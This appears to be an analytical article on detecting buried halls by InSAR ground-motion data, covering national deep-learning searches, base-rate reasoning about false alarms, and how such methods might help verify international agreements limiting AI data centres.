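An archive search needs images from before the dig, because InSAR measures every later position relative to the first image. Kuai, Hao and colleagues count this among the main obstacles to monitoring old structures by radar, since the series doesn't include any damage from before the first image (*Probabilistic framework for infrastructure deformation anomaly warning using InSAR observations*, 2026).

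It also matters how many images come before the dig. If an analyst compares the average position before and after a sudden movement, the error of the difference is

σ · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images before and after, and σ is the random error of each. Take 90 images with an error of 5 mm each. If 45 come before the dig, the error is about 1.05 mm. If 30 come before it, roughly a year of passes, the error hardly grows, to 1.1 mm. With only five earlier images it is 2.3 mm. A year of earlier images is therefore enough to deal with random noise, but it takes several years to learn how a site behaves in wet and dry seasons.

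The ground also has to reflect radar steadily from before the dig until after it. Construction makes this harder because bulldozers destroy old reflectors, and the new roofs and fences that replace them have no measurements from before the dig. The most useful points are on bare rock or old buildings above the hall, which the crews don't need to touch.

Once someone has named a site, analysts can process the images at full resolution, choose a reference point on similar rock nearby and test for a change on the date digging began. That date should come from another source, such as a photograph of the first spoil. If analysts instead choose the date of the biggest jump in the radar data, they will find an apparent change in almost any noisy series.

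### Ready-made maps of ground movement

The European Ground Motion Service, part of the EU's Copernicus programme, has already done much of the processing for the EU, Norway and several other European countries. It publishes Sentinel-1 results as individual points at full resolution, and as vertical and east-west movement on a 100 m grid. The strongest elastic and thermal movement above the example hall would fill only two or three grid squares, so the individual points are more useful for this purpose. The service updates its maps once a year, and recent releases each cover five years.

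Staniewicz and colleagues developed an algorithm that produces a similar map for NASA's OPERA project, with a value every 30 m. The map covers the United States and its territories, Canada within 200 km of the US border, and the mainland countries from Mexico to Panama. The algorithm can add new measurements within hours of a satellite pass because it does not reprocess the whole archive each time. That speed is useful after a landslide but makes little difference to someone studying a hall dug five years ago.

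Norway and Germany also run national services. No comparable open map appears to exist for China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Analysts can get free Sentinel-1 images of those countries but have to process the data themselves, which is practical for a few sites and expensive for a whole country.

### A neural network searches the United Kingdom

A national map contains too many points for people to examine by eye. *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment* (Anantrasirichai, Biggs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a neural network could search one. The British company SatSense supplied average rates of movement for 2015 to 2019, with about 64 million measurements from ascending passes and 29 million from descending ones.

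The network had already been trained to recognise ground movement around volcanoes. The team had too few real examples of British mines and tunnels to retrain it, so they simulated 10,000 examples of each. For mines, they used the Mogi model, with sources 3 to 80 m deep and volume changes of 2 to 1,000 m³. For tunnels, they simulated long troughs up to 10 mm deep, based on Giardina and colleagues' work at Crossrail. They added realistic noise to these examples and simulated others that contained only noise.

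The British measurements are sparse outside towns, and the network works only on a complete image, so the team filled the gaps by interpolation. The network also recognises movement by its fringes, and slow movement produces hardly any. The team therefore made the fringe cycle repeat every 14, 7, 3.5 and 1.75 mm a year instead of every 28, so that even slow movement produced some.

On simulated data, the network recognised about 99 per cent of the moving examples and wrongly flagged 2.09 per cent of the still ones. The published table gives 97.93 per cent for the moving examples, but two of its columns seem to be swapped, because the other numbers agree only if those columns are exchanged. Without interpolation, the network did little better than guessing.

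The team then tested the network on three places where they knew the ground was moving. The network detected sinking at Normanton and Castleford in Yorkshire, uplift in the South Derbyshire coalfield, and a line of subsidence above the Northern line extension, a pair of 3.2 km Underground tunnels between Battersea and Kennington. In the nationwide search, it also detected movement in well-known coalfields in Wales, the Midlands and the north of England.

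The version trained on tunnels found no other tunnelling subsidence in London. It missed Crossrail, where boring finished in May 2015, too early for most of the settlement to appear in these maps. Elsewhere, many of the lines it found were not tunnels. Some followed mined coal seams, and others followed roads, where measurements are denser than in adjacent fields. At Carradale in Scotland, it marked a rocky shore that appeared to be rising. Anantrasirichai and colleagues attribute the apparent rise to errors in the radar processing.

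Nobody checked all the detections on the ground, so the real false-alarm rate is unknown. Even the simulated rate of 2.09 per cent of images would be troublesome in a national search. Each image covered 2.24 by 2.24 km, so covering the United Kingdom would take about 48,000 of them side by side, and about 1,000 would produce false alarms.

The network also could not detect very local movement, such as a sinkhole, because such movement looks too much like noise. A well-built hall would be hard to detect mainly because the ground above it would move so slowly. The errors in the British maps vary gradually over distances of about a kilometre, so comparing a hall with the ground beside it removes much of the error. With mid-range values from the team's noise measurements, two places 150 m apart would still differ by about 0.6 mm a year by chance, even after averaging many points at each. The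 heat from the example hall would raise the ground only slightly faster than that, by about 0.7 mm a year over its first ten years.

### Detection and warning since 2020

Newer networks draw a box around each suspected subsidence bowl. In 2025, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one on real interferograms of Yangquan, the Chinese city where people had dug coal from inside their houses (*Automatic Detection of Mining Subsidence using InSAR and YOLOv11 Model*). They made about 120 interferograms from 50 Sentinel-1 images and marked the bowls by hand. They then rotated, flipped, scaled and cropped the interferograms to produce about 10,000 training samples.

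The network's best F1 score was 0.83. This score combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of real bowls that the network finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, one detection in six would be false and the network would miss one bowl in six. Performance could easily be worse in a new area, where Chen and colleagues had not yet tried the network. They held back a fifth of the interferograms for testing, but these showed the same district as the training set and probably many of the same bowls. The labels also covered only what a person could see in the interferograms, so the network was not trained to detect fainter movements.

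Kuai and colleagues worked on the different problem of recognising when a structure that engineers already monitor starts to behave abnormally. They used TerraSAR-X data to study three quay walls in Amsterdam. Two had collapsed, one in 2017 and the other in 2020, and part of the third had been damaged and replaced.

Kuai and colleagues' software divides a wall into sections. For each section, it combines the points from ascending and descending passes to estimate the vertical movement and its uncertainty, then calculates the probability that the section has moved further than an acceptable limit. The software issues a warning when this probability suddenly rises. A fixed threshold would be unreliable because the wall may have moved before the first image. They report that the warnings were timely and that the software issued none for the wall that had not collapsed.

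Three walls are too few to show how often the method would raise a false alarm across a city. The method also suits a wall that accelerates before it fails, whereas a hall that slowly warms the rock might never cause a sudden rise. But analysts could adapt it to a named site, since it accounts for the uncertainty in each measurement and checks for changes from the site's own past.

Analysts would have to choose points carefully, because the height of a TerraSAR-X point can be wrong by about 8.5 m, enough to confuse a quay with the building behind it. Kuai and colleagues excluded points more than 5 m high for this reason.

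### Ordinary causes of movement

The search of the United Kingdom turned up most of the innocent movements that an analyst looking for a hall would have to rule out:

| Cause | Example | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater | uplift at Canning Town in London, possibly after pumping for underground works stopped | well records, and whether the area is much wider than a hall |
| Landslides | slopes south of Kirkby Stephen in Cumbria | sideways movement, from two viewing directions |
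| Fill and stockpiles | a power station's coal yard in Newport | old photographs, and sinking that slows each year |
| Licensed works | slate quarries in north Wales and clay works in Devon | permits and site maps |
| Processing errors | the shore at Carradale | another reference point or program |

Some of these checks could also lead an analyst to dismiss a real hall. Drainage into the hall can look like pumping from a well, heat can look like returning groundwater, and a state can license its own hall as a mine.

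### One hall among thousands of moving patches

Suppose that a national map contains 5,000 moving patches of about the right size, and that one of them lies above an undeclared hall. A test based on size, shape and timing flags the hall with probability D and each ordinary patch with probability F. If there are n patches, the chance that a flagged patch is the hall is roughly

D/(D + (n − 1)F)

Suppose the detection rate D is 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate F is 2 per cent. These rates are invented, and 80 per cent is generous for a movement of a few millimetres. The test would then flag about 100 ordinary patches, so the chance that any one flagged patch is the hall is 0.8 per cent.

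Now suppose that an informant or a trail of equipment orders has narrowed the search to ten sites, one of which has the hall. The same test gives a very different result. The table also includes a second test, such as a search for unexplained spoil in photographs, which the hall passes 90 per cent of the time and an ordinary site 10 per cent of the time:

| Search | Ordinary sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is the hall |
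|---|---|---|
| 5,000 patches, radar only | 100 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 patches, both tests | 10 | 7% |
| 10 named sites, radar only | 0.18 | 82% |
| 10 named sites, both tests | 0.02 | 98% |

The second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's. They may not be, since an ordinary construction site can have both moving ground and a heap of rock. With radar alone, F would have to fall to about 0.016 per cent, or one false alarm in 6,000 patches, for a patch flagged in the national search to have an even chance of being the hall.

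In practice, a searcher would not know whether one of the ten sites had a hall. If there were a 50 per cent chance that one did, a flagged site would have the hall 68 per cent of the time. If the test flagged none of the ten, the chance that one of them had a hall would fall from 50 to 17 per cent.

That reassurance holds only if a hall would move the ground enough to detect. For a well-supported hall in strong rock, D might be only 10 per cent. Finding nothing at the ten sites would then lower the chance of a hall from 50 to 48 per cent, which hardly justifies the search. A radar record that shows no movement can be evidence against a badly built or heavily drained hall at those sites, but it is almost no evidence against a well-supported one in strong rock.

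### Hidden data centres in proposals for AI agreements

Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. Governments would want a way to check that others were not breaking such an agreement in undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Six include satellite surveillance, but only one includes geophysical MASINT, an intelligence term for measuring physical traces such as vibration, magnetism or gravity.

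*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests one method for detecting underground construction. InSAR could be another, although none of the verification proposals appears to name it. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory than rely on finding secret sites, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at training one model across many smaller data centres.

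Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about satellites in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They think infrared images could reveal a hidden data centre because its heat is hard to mask. But they also list ways to evade detection, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. A data centre in Norway's Lefdal mine already does both for commercial reasons. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite the discovery of new tunnelling in commercial satellite images of Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, although analysts had known for decades that the site was worth watching.

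Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellites as reliable for identifying data centres above 10 MW, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and possibly unreliable for smaller ones. The example hall is ten times that size. But data centres differ from warehouses in these images mainly in their cooling equipment, and a hall cooled by seawater might have very little of it on the surface. The 10 MW figure is therefore a poor guide to buried sites.

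A hidden hall also would not necessarily leave a noticeable gap in the world's chip supply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which has located only about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. It has traced many more to a company, but hundreds of thousands to millions still have no known owner. At 10,000 chips per 10 MW, a few hundred thousand would fill several 100 MW halls. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden sites to become impractical sooner than tracking new chips or controlling known sites, as AI systems come to need less computing power.

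Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give satellite images only a supplementary role because a determined state could get around them. They note that a state might build underground, but that this would cost more and involve more people, any of whom might talk. A buried hall would need miners, lorry drivers and pump crews as well as the usual staff. Baker and colleagues expect well-guarded secret sites to be hard to find from images, and put more trust in monitoring chips and in whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

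Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images can show roughly how much a country is investing in computing and power without its cooperation, but are of little use for checking what the computers are doing.

Underwater data centres have received closer attention as a hiding place than buried halls. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether they could be detected, then assesses detection by heat, sound and visual surveillance. A study of buried halls would also need to assess ground movement and spoil.

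### The case against satellite detection

In late 2024, Lennart Heim (one of Baker's co-authors) and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) accepts that images cannot show the chips but argues that the images are still good for checking construction.

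The developer of a data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, Epoch AI's method of counting cooling equipment gave a range of 200 to 500 MW for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW.

The locations of those two sites were already known. The Federation of American Scientists concedes that it may not be feasible to find even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because their buildings can look too ordinary. It suggests future research on radar but does not discuss ground movement. The sceptics' objection is even stronger for underground sites, because the roof, the foundations and much of the cooling equipment are out of sight.

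The Federation of American Scientists finds that construction is easier to follow in images than the operation of a finished site, and that old images are easier to obtain than new ones. The hillside above a finished hall may look undisturbed now, but archived images from four years ago may show a road, a spoil heap and a line of lorries.

Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite images to choose sites for inspectors to visit. InSAR is better suited to checking sites that are already suspected, because searching a whole country would produce many more false alarms. A whistleblower, a shipment of chips or an unexplained power line can narrow the search to a handful of sites, and analysts can then go back through the archived radar data for each one.
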